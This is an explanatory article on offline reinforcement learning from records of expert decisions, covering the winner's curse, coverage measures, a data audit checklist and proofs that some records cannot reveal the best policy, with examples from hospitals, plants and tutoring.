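# Learning from logged expert decisions when exploration is limited and the experts' errors are systematic

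## Learning better decisions from records of past ones

Offline reinforcement learning, or batch reinforcement learning, is the branch of machine learning concerned with finding good decision rules from a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, observes what follows and shifts towards the actions that turned out well. An offline program cannot try actions and learns only from existing records, such as the charts of patients a hospital's doctors have already treated, years of operators' settings at a chemical plant, or the exercises a tutoring company's students worked through.

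Many such records are valuable because they come from skilled people, who usually choose well. But these people rarely try actions other than the one they think is right, so the records show little about the alternatives. Experts may also make the same mistake every time the same situation comes up. Someone with such a record would like to use it to find a better rule than the experts' own, but risks adopting a worse one in the belief that it is better.

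### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the decision-maker faces a state, s, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results; takes an action, a, such as a treatment; and receives a reward, r, a number that scores what happened. The world then moves to a new state, s′, with a probability that depends only on s and a. This last condition, the Markov property, is demanding because the state has to include everything about the past that affects what comes next.

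A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. Because decisions have delayed effects, the score of a policy adds up rewards over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones, each further step of delay multiplying a reward by γ once more. The value of a policy in state s is the expected sum

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

when the decision-maker starts in s and follows the policy throughout. The horizon is how far ahead this sum effectively reaches. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, put it at 1/(1 − γ) steps, so that γ = 0.95 looks about 20 steps ahead and γ = 0.99 about 100. Other problems end after a fixed number of steps, and for those Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, adds up the rewards without discounting.

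The action-value Q(s, a) is the expected sum when the decision-maker takes action a first and follows the policy after that. The advantage of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

Logged data is a list of entries (s, a, r, s′), each giving a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. The policy that chose the actions is called the behaviour policy, and often nobody has written it down. According to *HOFLON* (2025), a study of controlling chemical plants during start-up, the behaviour policy in industrial logs can be any combination of manual operation and supervisory control. In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) had to estimate it from the logs of tutoring systems, where it may reflect the students' own choice of exercises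 as well as the system's rules.

### Three treatments

To illustrate these terms with an invented example, suppose doctors at a hospital have seen 1,000 patients in the same state and given each of them treatment A, B or C. The reward is 1 if the patient recovered and 0 if not. There is only one step, so discounting is not needed. Assume for now that the doctors knew nothing about these patients beyond what is in the record.

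| Treatment | Patients | Share of patients | Recovered | Recovery rate | Estimated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 890 | 89% | 534 | 60% | −1.7 points |
| B | 100 | 10% | 75 | 75% | +13.3 points |
| C | 10 | 1% | 8 | 80% | +18.3 points |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | 617 | 61.7% | 0 |

The behaviour policy here is the doctors' mix of the three treatments (89%, 10% and 1%), and its estimated value is the overall recovery rate of 61.7%. The treatment the doctors favoured has a slightly negative advantage, and the two they seldom used have positive advantages.

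### Why the learner cannot simply experiment

Someone who doubted the figure for C would want to test it by giving C to a few hundred more patients. Reinforcement learning programs routinely try actions to learn their effects, which is called exploration. Their early attempts are often bad, but this does no harm in a computer game. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that the harm is real when the environment includes patients, customers or students. Simulation is not an easy alternative, because accurate simulators of human biology and psychology are hard to build.

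Most research on reinforcement learning in healthcare uses existing records because exploration is unsafe, according to Zhao (2026) in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. Slow feedback adds to the problem. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) mention clinical tests and crop management, where the result of a decision may take years to appear and a bad policy could stay in force until then. Researchers do run some experiments in mobile health, where they randomise the messages that a phone app sends, but Zhao notes that the same rapid randomisation would be unethical for a high-risk treatment.

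*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) rules out running partly trained controllers on real chemical plants because of safety and cost. But plants have plenty of historical data, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) observes, so there is a strong incentive to learn from it. In education, online experiments on students can also be expensive or raise ethical objections, and a policy tuned on simulated students may fit the simulator's quirks. Girard and colleagues therefore worked from logs, the largest of which covers 100,000 students and nearly three million answers on Pix, a platform for digital skills. Even that log includes only the exercises that students encountered.

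### Copying the experts, doing no worse, doing best

What the holder of a record can hope for depends on what they ask of it, and there are three goals in common use.

The least ambitious approach is to copy the experts. Imitation learning needs only pairs of states and actions. It can work without any record of rewards, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes missing rewards as the typical case. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict what the expert would do. In the example with three treatments, a model that reproduces the doctors' mix of treatments gets the same 61.7% as they do, while one that always gives their most common treatment, A, gets 60%. A more elaborate form, apprenticeship learning, tries to infer the experts' goals from their choices.

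Copying past decisions can work better than it sounds. In a classroom study with 104 undergraduates, reported in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) tested a tutoring policy that he derived from the recorded choices of 244 earlier students. After adjustment for prior knowledge, it led to better test results than a reward-seeking policy trained on 2,716 students. The two policies differed in their training data as well as their goal, so the result does not isolate the merit of copying. A copy of a flawed expert also has the expert's flaws. In the guarantee that Kumar and colleagues derive for behavioural cloning, part of the possible loss comes from the distance between the experts and the best policy, and more data does not reduce that part.

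A second goal is to do no worse than the experts, and better where possible. Laroche and colleagues call this safe policy improvement and state it as a requirement on the new policy: with probability at least 1 − δ,

value of the new policy ≥ value of the behaviour policy − ζ.

δ is the risk of failure that the user will accept, and ζ is the loss that the user will tolerate. With δ at 5% and ζ at one percentage point, the hospital would accept at most a 5% chance that the recovery rate falls by more than one percentage point. Changing nothing trivially meets this requirement, so the task is to find changes that also meet it. Moving patients from A to B is the obvious candidate, since there are records of 100 patients for B.

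The most ambitious goal is to learn the best possible policy. The learner's shortfall is then the difference in value between that policy and the one it found, regardless of what the experts did. Che observes that a fixed dataset limits how good a policy any algorithm can learn from it, which raises the question of what happens when a learner aims for the best possible policy anyway.

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) argue in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* that when exploration is limited and the experts make systematic errors, it may not be feasible to learn the best policy without risking adopting one that performs poorly compared with the experts' own.

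Random errors vary between occasions and between doctors, so the record includes a range of alternatives, some of which may be better than the usual choice. A systematic error is the same mistake repeated in the same kind of state, so the record contains many examples of the mistake and hardly any of the correction. Sharma and colleagues simulate this with a "careless" expert who crosses a grid of 100 squares optimally except in a few squares, where the expert takes the worst action with probability 0.9.

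They use the thesis to motivate a cautious method, which recommends a few changes supported by good evidence and otherwise defers to the experts. They do not prove the thesis in general, but the three treatments are enough to show how the harm can occur.

### How a search for the best finds something worse

A search for the highest average picks C. But C's 80% rests on ten patients, and one recovery more or fewer would move it by ten percentage points. The same change would move B's average by one point and A's by about a tenth of a point. Suppose that C's true recovery rate is 40%. The chance of eight or more recoveries among ten patients is then

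45 × 0.4⁸ × 0.6² + 10 × 0.4⁹ × 0.6 + 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2%. If C were the only rare treatment on the books, the hospital might reasonably discount such a stroke of luck.

A search, however, covers every option. Suppose there are 100 treatments like C, each with ten patients and a true recovery rate of 40%. The chance that none of them reaches eight recoveries is (1 − 0.0123)¹⁰⁰, or about 29%. So about 71% of the time, at least one of them looks as good as C does in the table, and the search will rank it above A and B. With 20 patients per treatment instead of ten, the chance that a given treatment shows 80% or better drops to about 0.03%, and the chance that at least one of the hundred does so drops to about 3%.

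If the rates for A and B are right but C's is really 40%, the doctors' existing mix of treatments cures about 61.3% of patients. A hospital that switched everyone to C would expect about 183 more recoveries per 1,000 patients than it has now, but would get about 213 fewer.

Statisticians and economists call this the winner's curse, and management researchers also call it "post-decision surprise" or "the optimizer's curse" (*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, 2025). It can occur even with a good, unbiased model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that even when errors average out to zero, the estimate for the chosen policy is too high if the same data are used to choose the policy and to score it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes the same upward bias in randomised trials when experimenters pick the arm with the highest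 average. Expert records differ in having very unequal sample sizes, so the averages for options the experts rarely chose vary far more by chance than the averages for their favourites. Zhao makes this point about healthcare, where a learned policy may recommend rare actions exactly where the data support them least.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) turned this observation into a theorem in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. In their illustration, the best action always gives a reward of ½, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. If an inferior action appears only once in the data and happens to give 1, its average is 1, so choosing the highest average would select it. They prove that for any record of 500 entries or more, there is a problem of this general kind in which the experts take the best action about 91% of the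 time, but choosing the highest average loses nearly 0.3 in expectation, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. Copying the experts' most common action would almost never fail there. The theorem does not cover every way of choosing from the data, and penalizing actions with small samples avoids this particular failure.

The error has more chances to occur when decisions are made in sequence. For the best policy, Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the largest Q in the next state. A learner that solves this equation with estimates from a record takes the largest estimate in every state, even when it is too high by chance, and uses it to calculate the values of earlier states. Laroche and colleagues saw the result on a grid of only 25 squares with four possible moves. The policy that supplied the data made some moves so rarely that even large datasets contained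 them only once or twice. A standard method for finding the best policy improved on the original policy on average, but fairly often it returned what they call "catastrophic policies". They then collected new data on the same grid with a policy that moved at random and so explored more, and the same method became safe once it had 100 trajectories, or complete runs through the grid.

Where experts almost never took an action, there may not even be a usable average, and the learner has to rely on an assumption instead. ICU-Sepsis, a test problem built from intensive-care records, has 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Of the 17,825 possible pairs, only 2,238 occur more than 20 times, the threshold for the benchmark to estimate what happens next. By default, it treats the remaining actions in a state as equivalent to the average of the well-recorded ones; a second setting assumes that they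 kill the patient. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) scored a policy that picks treatments at random. Under the default it saves 78.0% of patients, about as many as the clinicians' 78.2%, and under the second setting 0.8%. Treatment C, with only ten patients, would also fall below the threshold, so neither setting would use those patients' outcomes. The default would give it a recovery rate of 67.5%, halfway between A and B, and the second setting would give it a rate of zero.

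## Measuring which choices the records cover

Anyone with a record of decisions can check which choices it covers before running a learning algorithm. The basic check requires only the states and actions, and much of it is counting.

### Counting within each state

The first quantity is n(s, a), the number of times action a appears in state s. Dividing it by n(s), the total for the state, estimates the behaviour policy's probability of choosing that action there. The 1,000 patients who received treatments A, B and C were all in one state. Suppose the same hospital has records of 10,000 patients in four states, with one decision per patient, and an auditor considers a treatment well sampled in a state if at least 50 patients there received it.

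| State | Patients | A | B | C | Well-sampled treatments | Effective number of treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 890 | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 5,990 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2,900 | 20 | 2,860 | 20 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 100 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 0 | 2.9 |
| All | 10,000 | 6,940 | 3,003 | 57 | | |

The last column is exp(−Σ p log p), where p runs over the estimated probabilities of the treatments in that state. It equals 1 if the doctors always choose the same treatment and 3 if they use all three equally often.

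Within the states, the choice of treatment is almost fixed, although the hospital appears to use both A and B freely in the bottom row, where 69% of patients received one and 30% the other. Only state 1 has two well-sampled treatments, so the record supports a comparison in one state out of four and for 10% of patients. The doctors vary their choices most in state 4, but it had too few patients for that variation to be of much use.

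The threshold of 50 is a judgement about how much noise is tolerable. If a treatment's true recovery rate is 60%, the standard error of the observed rate is about 15 percentage points with ten patients, 7 with 50, 5 with 100 and 1.5 with 1,000. Someone trying to detect a gain of five points would want far more than 50 patients on each treatment.

Sharma and colleagues also use the total number of well-sampled pairs, here four out of twelve. Their method's guarantee depends on this total, not on the size of the full table. With fewer well-sampled pairs, fewer estimates can be wrong by chance, but the method also has fewer places to improve on the experts.

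When records contain many decisions per patient, the auditor should count patients as well as entries. Fifty entries from five patients who stayed in the same state for days are much weaker evidence than fifty entries from fifty patients. Sharma and colleagues include only the first matching entry from each trajectory in their mathematical analysis, but in practice they use every matching entry to reduce the variance.

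### Large records with little exploration

State 2 has more patients than the other three states together, but it is nearly useless for comparing treatments. The doctors give B to eight in 6,000 patients in that state, so at the present rate the hospital would need 37,500 patients there before 50 had received B. It would need 150,000 before 50 had received C. If the doctors followed a fixed rule, no number of patients would be enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) describes the same problem in data from fixed heuristics, where each state appears with only one action and a learner has great difficulty outperforming the heuristic.

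A record with little exploration may still look varied. An operator who always sets a valve to 40% at a certain pressure will produce very different logs as the raw material changes, but none of them will contain a setting of 50% at that pressure. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021), in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did not find support in their data for some researchers' suggestion that randomness in the environment can replace exploration. They argue that a learner cannot tell what influence a deterministic policy's actions had, even when the policy passes through many different situations.

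Valve settings and drug doses can take any value in a range, so the auditor cannot count how often each one was chosen. Swazinna and colleagues train a neural network to predict the mean and standard deviation of the operator's action in each state. The average predicted standard deviation over the record measures how much the operators vary their actions, and a low average suggests that they followed a nearly fixed rule. The method tends to overestimate the variation in states that the operators seldom visited, so a high value there needs checking against the raw entries.

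Purely random behaviour covers the actions well, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* notes, but only in the states it reaches. A controller that moved valves at random might never bring a chemical plant to full production. Its log would then include every valve setting during failed start-ups but contain no data on normal running.

### Coverage of a policy

To judge whether a record is adequate for a particular policy, the auditor has to compare what is in the record with what the policy would do and where it would lead. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that a policy π would spend in state s taking action a, with later steps weighted less because of discounting. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the record's entries with that state and action. The concentrability coefficient of the policy is the largest ratio between the two:

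C(π) = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a), over all states s and actions a.

Jiang and Xie define 0/0 as zero and any positive number divided by zero as infinity. A pair missing from the data therefore has no effect on the coefficient if the policy would never visit it, but even one missing pair that the policy would visit makes the coefficient infinite. A coefficient of 10 means that every pair appears in the data at least a tenth as often as the policy would visit it.

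C* is the coefficient of the best policy. Kumar and colleagues point out that C* = 1 corresponds to data from the best policy itself. For any one pair, the ratio is a product of two parts:

How often a policy π takes action a in state s, relative to how often the data contain that state and action together, equals (how often π reaches s ÷ how often the data contain s) × (π's probability of a in s ÷ the experts' probability of a in s).

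Suppose the experts and the best policy reach a state equally often, and the best policy always takes a certain action there. If the experts take that action 10% of the time, the ratio is 1 × 1/0.1 = 10. If they never take it, the ratio is infinite. If they take it 10% of the time but the best policy reaches the state four times as often as they do, the ratio is 40. Since C* is the maximum of these ratios, it is at least as large as the ratio at any one state, even if that state is rare and matters little.

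In the original example, which has a single state, the policy of always giving A has a coefficient of 1/0.89, or about 1.1. The coefficient is 10 for always giving B and 100 for always giving C.

Single-policy coverage requires a finite coefficient for one policy, such as the best one. All-policy coverage requires a single finite limit that holds for every policy the learner might consider. In the example, that limit is 100. Che calls all-policy coverage a strong condition that is difficult to satisfy. Jiang and Xie give an example in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With three treatments and ten decisions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, and at least one policy has a coefficient of 59,049 or more, whatever the data.

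Single-policy coverage is enough for some pessimistic methods, which rate actions lower when there is little evidence about them. Jiang and Xie show that such a method can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data do not cover the best policy. The error in their guarantee grows with the square root of C(π)/n, where n is the number of entries, so a policy with C(π) = 10 needs ten times as many entries as one with C(π) = 1 for the same guarantee.

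Copying the experts is more sensitive to C*. With the total reward capped at 1, the bound that Kumar and colleagues derive for behavioural cloning includes the term (C* − 1)H/2, where H is the horizon. Leaving aside constant factors, for a horizon of 20 steps this term is 0.1 when C* is 1.01 and 1 when C* is 1.1, at which point the bound guarantees nothing. The copy may still perform well, since the bound describes the worst case.

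The coefficient is a ratio and does not depend on the size of the record. If the experts take an action 10% of the time in a state, the ratio is 10 whether the state has 50 entries or 5,000, but there are about five examples of the action in the first case and about 500 in the second. An audit should therefore give the counts alongside the coefficient.

### Auditing a named candidate

C* is useful for stating theorems, but an auditor can seldom report it, because calculating it requires the best policy, and anyone who had that policy would not need to learn from the record. Even for a known policy, the coefficient depends on how often the policy would reach each state, and so on how patients or machines would respond to it. Jiang and Xie note that this makes the coefficient generally inaccessible, except in problems with a single state. Sharma and colleagues add that it can be arbitrarily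 large in real data.

An auditor can, however, examine a specific candidate policy, which might come from a clinical guideline, a senior operator or a first run of a learning algorithm. Suppose a candidate gives B to all patients in states 1 and 2 of the hospital's record and leaves practice in states 3 and 4 as it is. Each patient has one decision, so the new policy does not change how often the states occur. In state 1, 100 patients received B, and the candidate's ratio is 10. In state 2, eight patients received B, and the ratio is 6,000/8 = 750. Dropping the change in state 2 lowers the candidate's coefficient from 750 to 10.

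When decisions follow one another, the auditor also has to trace which states the candidate's actions lead to. One way is to simulate runs by starting from the recorded first states, applying the candidate's actions, drawing each next state from the entries for that state and action, and repeating. A run stops when the candidate chooses an action with too few entries to draw a reliable next state. The share of runs that reach the end is a useful summary, and small gaps reduce it quickly. If each step has an independent 5% chance of meeting a poorly sampled action, only about 36% of runs last 20 steps.

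This audit is narrower in scope than C*. It can show that the record covers a proposed change, but it cannot rule out a better policy that nobody has proposed. For a hospital deciding whether to adopt a particular change, the relevant question is usually whether the record covers that change.

### States with many features

Few patients share exactly the same age, blood pressure and laboratory results. If the state includes all of these, almost every recorded state has an exact count of one for the treatment the patient received and zero for the others. Sharma and colleagues therefore count neighbours, redefining n(s, a) as the number of entries with action a whose states lie within a distance r of s.

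A larger radius includes more neighbours but means averaging over patients whose prospects differ more. This averaging weakens the guarantee that Sharma and colleagues prove by three times the largest difference in action-value between any point and its neighbours. They tried the method on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, using a radius of 10 and a threshold of 50 neighbours. For more than 95% of decisions, no treatment both reached the threshold and looked at least as good as the doctors' average.

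The result depends on how the auditor measures distance. Sharma and colleagues use Euclidean distance, which they list as a limitation. In raw units, a patient with a blood pressure of 65 mmHg and a lactate level of 2 mmol/L is at distance 6 from someone with the same pressure and a lactate level of 8, and at distance 10 from someone with the same lactate level and a pressure of 75. The first of these counts as the nearer neighbour despite having a much more dangerous lactate level. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the effect of the units but still gives an irrelevant measurement the same weight as a vital one. Sharma and colleagues suggest trying other measures such as bisimulation distance, which treats states as close if they lead to similar rewards and next states.

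Close neighbours become rare when there are many features, and no choice of distance measure fully fixes this. Suppose 100,000 patients are spread evenly over the range of every feature, and a neighbour must lie within a tenth of the range on either side for each feature. Away from the edges, a patient has about 4,000 neighbours with two features, about 32 with five, and an expected 0.01 with ten.

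Statisticians study this problem under the name "overlap". For two treatments, strict overlap means that every patient, whatever their recorded features, has a probability between η and 1 − η of receiving each treatment, for some fixed η above zero. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that this condition becomes harder to meet as the number of features grows. Strict overlap limits how far the two treatment groups can differ in their average features. If the treatments are equally common, η is 0.1, and the features are independent within each group, the mean difference per feature can be at most 0.84 standard deviations with ten features, 0.27 with 100, and 0.08 with 1,000.

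Doctors who choose treatments by examining their patients will rarely produce groups that similar. The limit is looser if the features are strongly correlated. If a few underlying factors account for most of the variation, the limit need not shrink as the auditor adds features.

D'Amour and colleagues also prove that, under strict overlap, no model can predict the treatment from the features with an accuracy above 1 − η. An auditor can use this result by training a model on part of the record and testing it on the rest. If the model predicts 97% of the remaining choices correctly, η can be at most about 3%. Analysts often respond to poor overlap by trimming, which means discarding the patients whose treatment was almost certain. To keep only patients with a treatment probability between 10% and 90%, an analyst would have to discard at least 70% of this record, because the share that remains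 is at most 0.03/0.1. The conclusions would then apply only to the remaining patients.

Leaving features out makes the counts look better but risks omitting a factor that affected both the choice and the outcome. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the tradeoff: recording more features makes it more plausible that the record includes every such factor, but it also makes the choice more predictable. An auditor can safely drop some features, such as a staff rota that influenced the treatment but did not otherwise affect recovery. D'Amour and colleagues discuss modelling assumptions that help in other cases, but only if they are true. One is that the doctors' choice depends on only a few of the features. Another is that the treatment has the same effect on everyone, so results from patients with good overlap apply to the rest.

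A model of values can fill gaps in a similar way. If the benefit of a drug rises linearly with the dose, records of 10 mg and 30 mg are enough to estimate the effect of 20 mg, even though the ratio for 20 mg is infinite. Jiang and Xie define coverage for such models by the combinations of features in the data, and this kind of coefficient can be finite when C(π) is infinite. The estimate for 20 mg then depends on the assumption of linearity as well as on the patient records.

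Simple geometric checks can also mislead. One tests whether each patient lies inside the convex hull of the other treatment group, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains the whole group. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), a study of severe sepsis, includes a simulation in which the two groups have identical distributions, yet the number of patients who pass the check drops substantially as the number of features rises. A patient may therefore fail the check because of the number of features rather than any difference in how doctors treated the patients.

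### How well dataset measures predict success

Researchers have tried to predict how well learning will go from one or two numbers that summarise the whole dataset. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes two such measures. Trajectory quality is the average return (total reward per run) in the data, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 1. State-action coverage is the number of distinct state-action pairs in the dataset, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size.

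In the study, researchers used nine algorithms to train 6,750 policies on 150 datasets from six simulated tasks. Expert data had high quality and low coverage on average. Behavioural cloning did well only where trajectory quality was high. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which choose the action with the highest estimated value even when little data supports the estimate, needed high coverage. Methods that keep the new policy close to the data did well if either quality or coverage was high, or if both were moderate.

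*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) supports the same conclusion. DQN needed a certain amount of coverage even when the data were rich in rewards, while conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method, learned robustly from good trajectories regardless of coverage. These results favour methods that stay close to the data for a hospital whose doctors are skilled but tend to make the same choices out of habit.

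The coverage measure counts each pair once, however often it appears, which is a weakness when outcomes vary by chance. In the original example, ten patients on treatment C would score the same as 500. The researchers designed the measure for deterministic tasks, in which one trial of an action reveals its effect. Their reference dataset also came from a program that had explored freely, and a hospital has no such program. They scored each algorithm by the best policy it produced during training, which they found by testing in the simulator.

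Several later studies rate coverage above quality. In *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which deals with large populations of interacting agents, performance correlated strongly with coverage. It was only weakly related to trajectory quality, except in the extreme cases of expert and fully random data. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) recommends that people who control data collection prioritize coverage over quality, particularly around the states the best policy is likely to visit.

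In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained a cautious algorithm to schedule factory jobs on machines. It did better with data from random schedules than from stronger methods such as genetic algorithms. They attribute this to two features of the problem. Each step's reward exactly tracks the increase in total completion time, and every schedule for a given problem has the same number of steps, however bad it is. They note that in other benchmarks, random data are usually the worst source and slightly noisy expert data the best. The scheduling result is poor evidence for randomising treatments, because medical records in which the only reward is survival and stays vary in length have neither feature.

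Swazinna and colleagues looked for measures that need no reference dataset. One is the gap between the best and the average return in the record, divided by the average. The other is the variation in actions described above. A combined score gives the first measure twice the weight of the second. They compared the resulting rankings of 28 benchmark datasets with the improvements that published algorithms had achieved on them, using rank correlation, where 1 means identical order.

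| Measure | 16 industrial-control datasets | 12 simulated-robot datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and average return | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Variation in actions | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Combined score | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Variation in actions predicted performance poorly on the industrial data because of five datasets from a very poor controller. Random actions outperformed that controller, so adding more of them raised the average return and left less room for improvement. Without those five datasets, the correlation rose to 0.83. Three robot datasets collected with random actions had very different results, because exploration helps only if it reaches useful states. One allowed an improvement of almost 16 times the original average, another about 4.5 times, and the third hardly any. A cruder measure, the volume of the region between the lowest and highest recorded value of each feature, showed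 no relation to performance.

The return gap would be of little use to the hospital. Each patient's reward is either 0 or 1, so the best return is 1 if anyone recovers. With an average of 0.617, the measure is 0.62, whichever treatments produced that recovery rate. The combined score may help a company decide which of several control problems to work on first, as Swazinna and colleagues intended. The counts for a particular change are more informative for deciding whether that change has support.

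### An audit checklist

The checks below use only the recorded states and actions, so they cannot show whether doctors who chose an unusual treatment knew something missing from the records.

| Check | Bad result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Count patients for each state and action | Most alternatives fall below the threshold | Differences between actions may be chance |
| Find the share of patients in states with two or more well-sampled actions | The share is close to zero | The record may support copying the experts but allows few comparisons |
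| Estimate how much the experts vary their actions in each state | Large states have an effective number close to 1 | More records of the same practice will add little |
| Look up the counts and ratios for a named candidate | Some ratios are very large or infinite | Remove those changes from the candidate or collect new data on them |
| Trace the candidate through the recorded transitions | Few runs reach the end | Its long-term value depends on guesses about unrecorded choices |
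| Repeat neighbour counts with other radii and distances | Counts are adequate only with a wide radius | The evidence comes from dissimilar cases |
| Predict the experts' choice from the recorded features | Accuracy is close to 100% | Similar patients rarely received different treatments, so comparisons need a smaller group or stronger assumptions |

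## Why some records cannot reveal the best policy

An audit may show that the experts never took a certain action, or took it too rarely to compare it with others. A better learning algorithm alone cannot make up for the missing data, because the same record can arise whether the action works well or badly.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose the doctors give treatment A to every patient in a certain state, and 60% of them recover. No patient there has ever received treatment D. The hospital could be in either of two worlds:

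| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate with A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Recovery rate with D | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Best treatment | D | A |
| Change if a new policy gives D with probability p | +0.3p | −0.5p |

The argument that no algorithm can do well in both worlds has four steps:

1. The doctors never use D, so its recovery rate has no influence on the record. Every possible record is exactly as likely in World 1 as in World 2.
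2. An algorithm has only the record to work from, and perhaps some random numbers. Its average probability p of giving D is therefore the same in both worlds.
3. Any p above zero raises the expected recovery rate by 0.3p in World 1 and lowers it by 0.5p in World 2.
4. To be sure of doing no worse than the doctors, the algorithm has to set p to 0, and it then misses the whole gain in World 1. To find the best policy in World 1, it has to set p to 1, which costs 50 percentage points in World 2.

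A larger record does not help, since step 1 holds however many patients it contains. Compromises help little. A hospital that tolerates a loss of one percentage point in World 2 can set p to 0.02, but it would then gain only 0.6 points in World 1. Setting p to 0.375 minimises the larger of the two possible shortfalls from the best policy, but the shortfall is still about 19 points in each world, and in World 2 the best policy is the doctors' own.

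For problems with one decision per case, *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves a related result about a standard method, inverse propensity scoring. The method estimates a new policy's value by reweighting the recorded rewards, giving more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one did. Actions missing from the record add nothing to the sum, so the method in effect gives them a reward of zero. If rewards run from −1 to 0, that is the best possible reward. Suppose a policy has a true value of −0.7, takes untried actions 60% of the time, and earns −1 whenever it does. Even with unlimited data, the method would estimate its value at −0.1. If rewards instead run from 0 to 1, the method in effect gives untried actions the lowest possible reward.

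The problem remains even when the experts occasionally take an action. If the doctors gave D to one patient in 1,000, a record of 500 patients would have about a 61% chance of containing no case of it. *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) proves a limit on how well any offline algorithm can do in one-decision problems, by constructing problems with different best policies but similar records.

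### Assumptions that break the tie

A hospital can work out which of the two worlds it is in if it knows something that is not in the record. For example, D might be a higher dose of the drug used in A. If the doctors know that the recovery rate never falls as the dose rises within this range, D must cure at least 60% of patients, which rules out World 2.

Prior knowledge can also favor one policy without establishing that it is best. If the hospital gives World 1 a probability of q, perhaps because of a trial elsewhere, switching to D changes the expected recovery rate by 0.3q − 0.5(1 − q). Switching therefore raises the expected rate when q is above 62.5%, but it still lowers the actual rate by 50 percentage points if World 2 is the real one.

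An analyst could also use results from similar states, for example by assuming that B works as well in state 2 of the hospital's record as in state 1, where more patients received it. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate for state 2 will be wrong too, and the eight patients who received B there are too few to reveal the error.

The doctors' avoidance of D may be evidence for World 2, but only if they had good reasons to avoid it, and someone who suspects a systematic error cannot assume they did.

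Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways of handling untried actions: forbidding them, extrapolating their rewards from recorded ones, and allowing only policies that rarely use them. The third was particularly effective in their experiments. Forbidding D is safe in both worlds but gives up the gain in World 1.

Trying D on three new patients and going with the majority result would identify the right world about 97% of the time. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar method, which uses the log for recorded actions and experiments only with the missing ones.

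### The combination lock

When decisions follow one another, a record can miss the best policy even if the experts sometimes try every action. In *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) calculated how much data finding the best policy can require. They assume that someone chooses the best possible behaviour policy in advance, without knowing how the environment works, and cannot adjust it as data come in.

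For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per run, they prove that any algorithm that reliably comes within ε of the best policy's value needs on the order of

A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

complete runs in the worst case.

The proof uses a combination lock, which has a row of H states and a dead end. In each state of the row, one action leads to the next state and every other action leads to the dead end. The only reward comes from taking the right action in the last state of the row. This reward has a standard deviation of 1, and its average is +2ε in one world and −2ε in another. The two worlds are otherwise identical, so a run gives no information about which one is real unless it takes the right action in every state of the row.

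With two actions and 20 steps, random behaviour enters the combination about once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 runs. A log of that many runs has a 37% chance of containing no successes. Even one success would not be enough, because the reward is noisy. For ε = 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, the bound in the proof is about 21 million runs.

Almost all of these runs are needed because the last state is hard to reach. If a simulator let the learner start in any state and take any action, 42 draws would show where every action leads, since the lock has 21 states and two actions. About 68 more draws of the final action would give the sign of its average reward with 95% reliability. For discounted problems in general, Xiao and colleagues estimate that this kind of free sampling requires about SAH³/ε² draws, ignoring logarithmic factors. That number grows polynomially with the horizon, so doubling the horizon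 multiplies it by eight. Without such a simulator, going from 20 to 40 steps in a large enough lock multiplies the number of runs by more than a million. A hospital cannot sample freely because it cannot place patients at a chosen stage of an illness.

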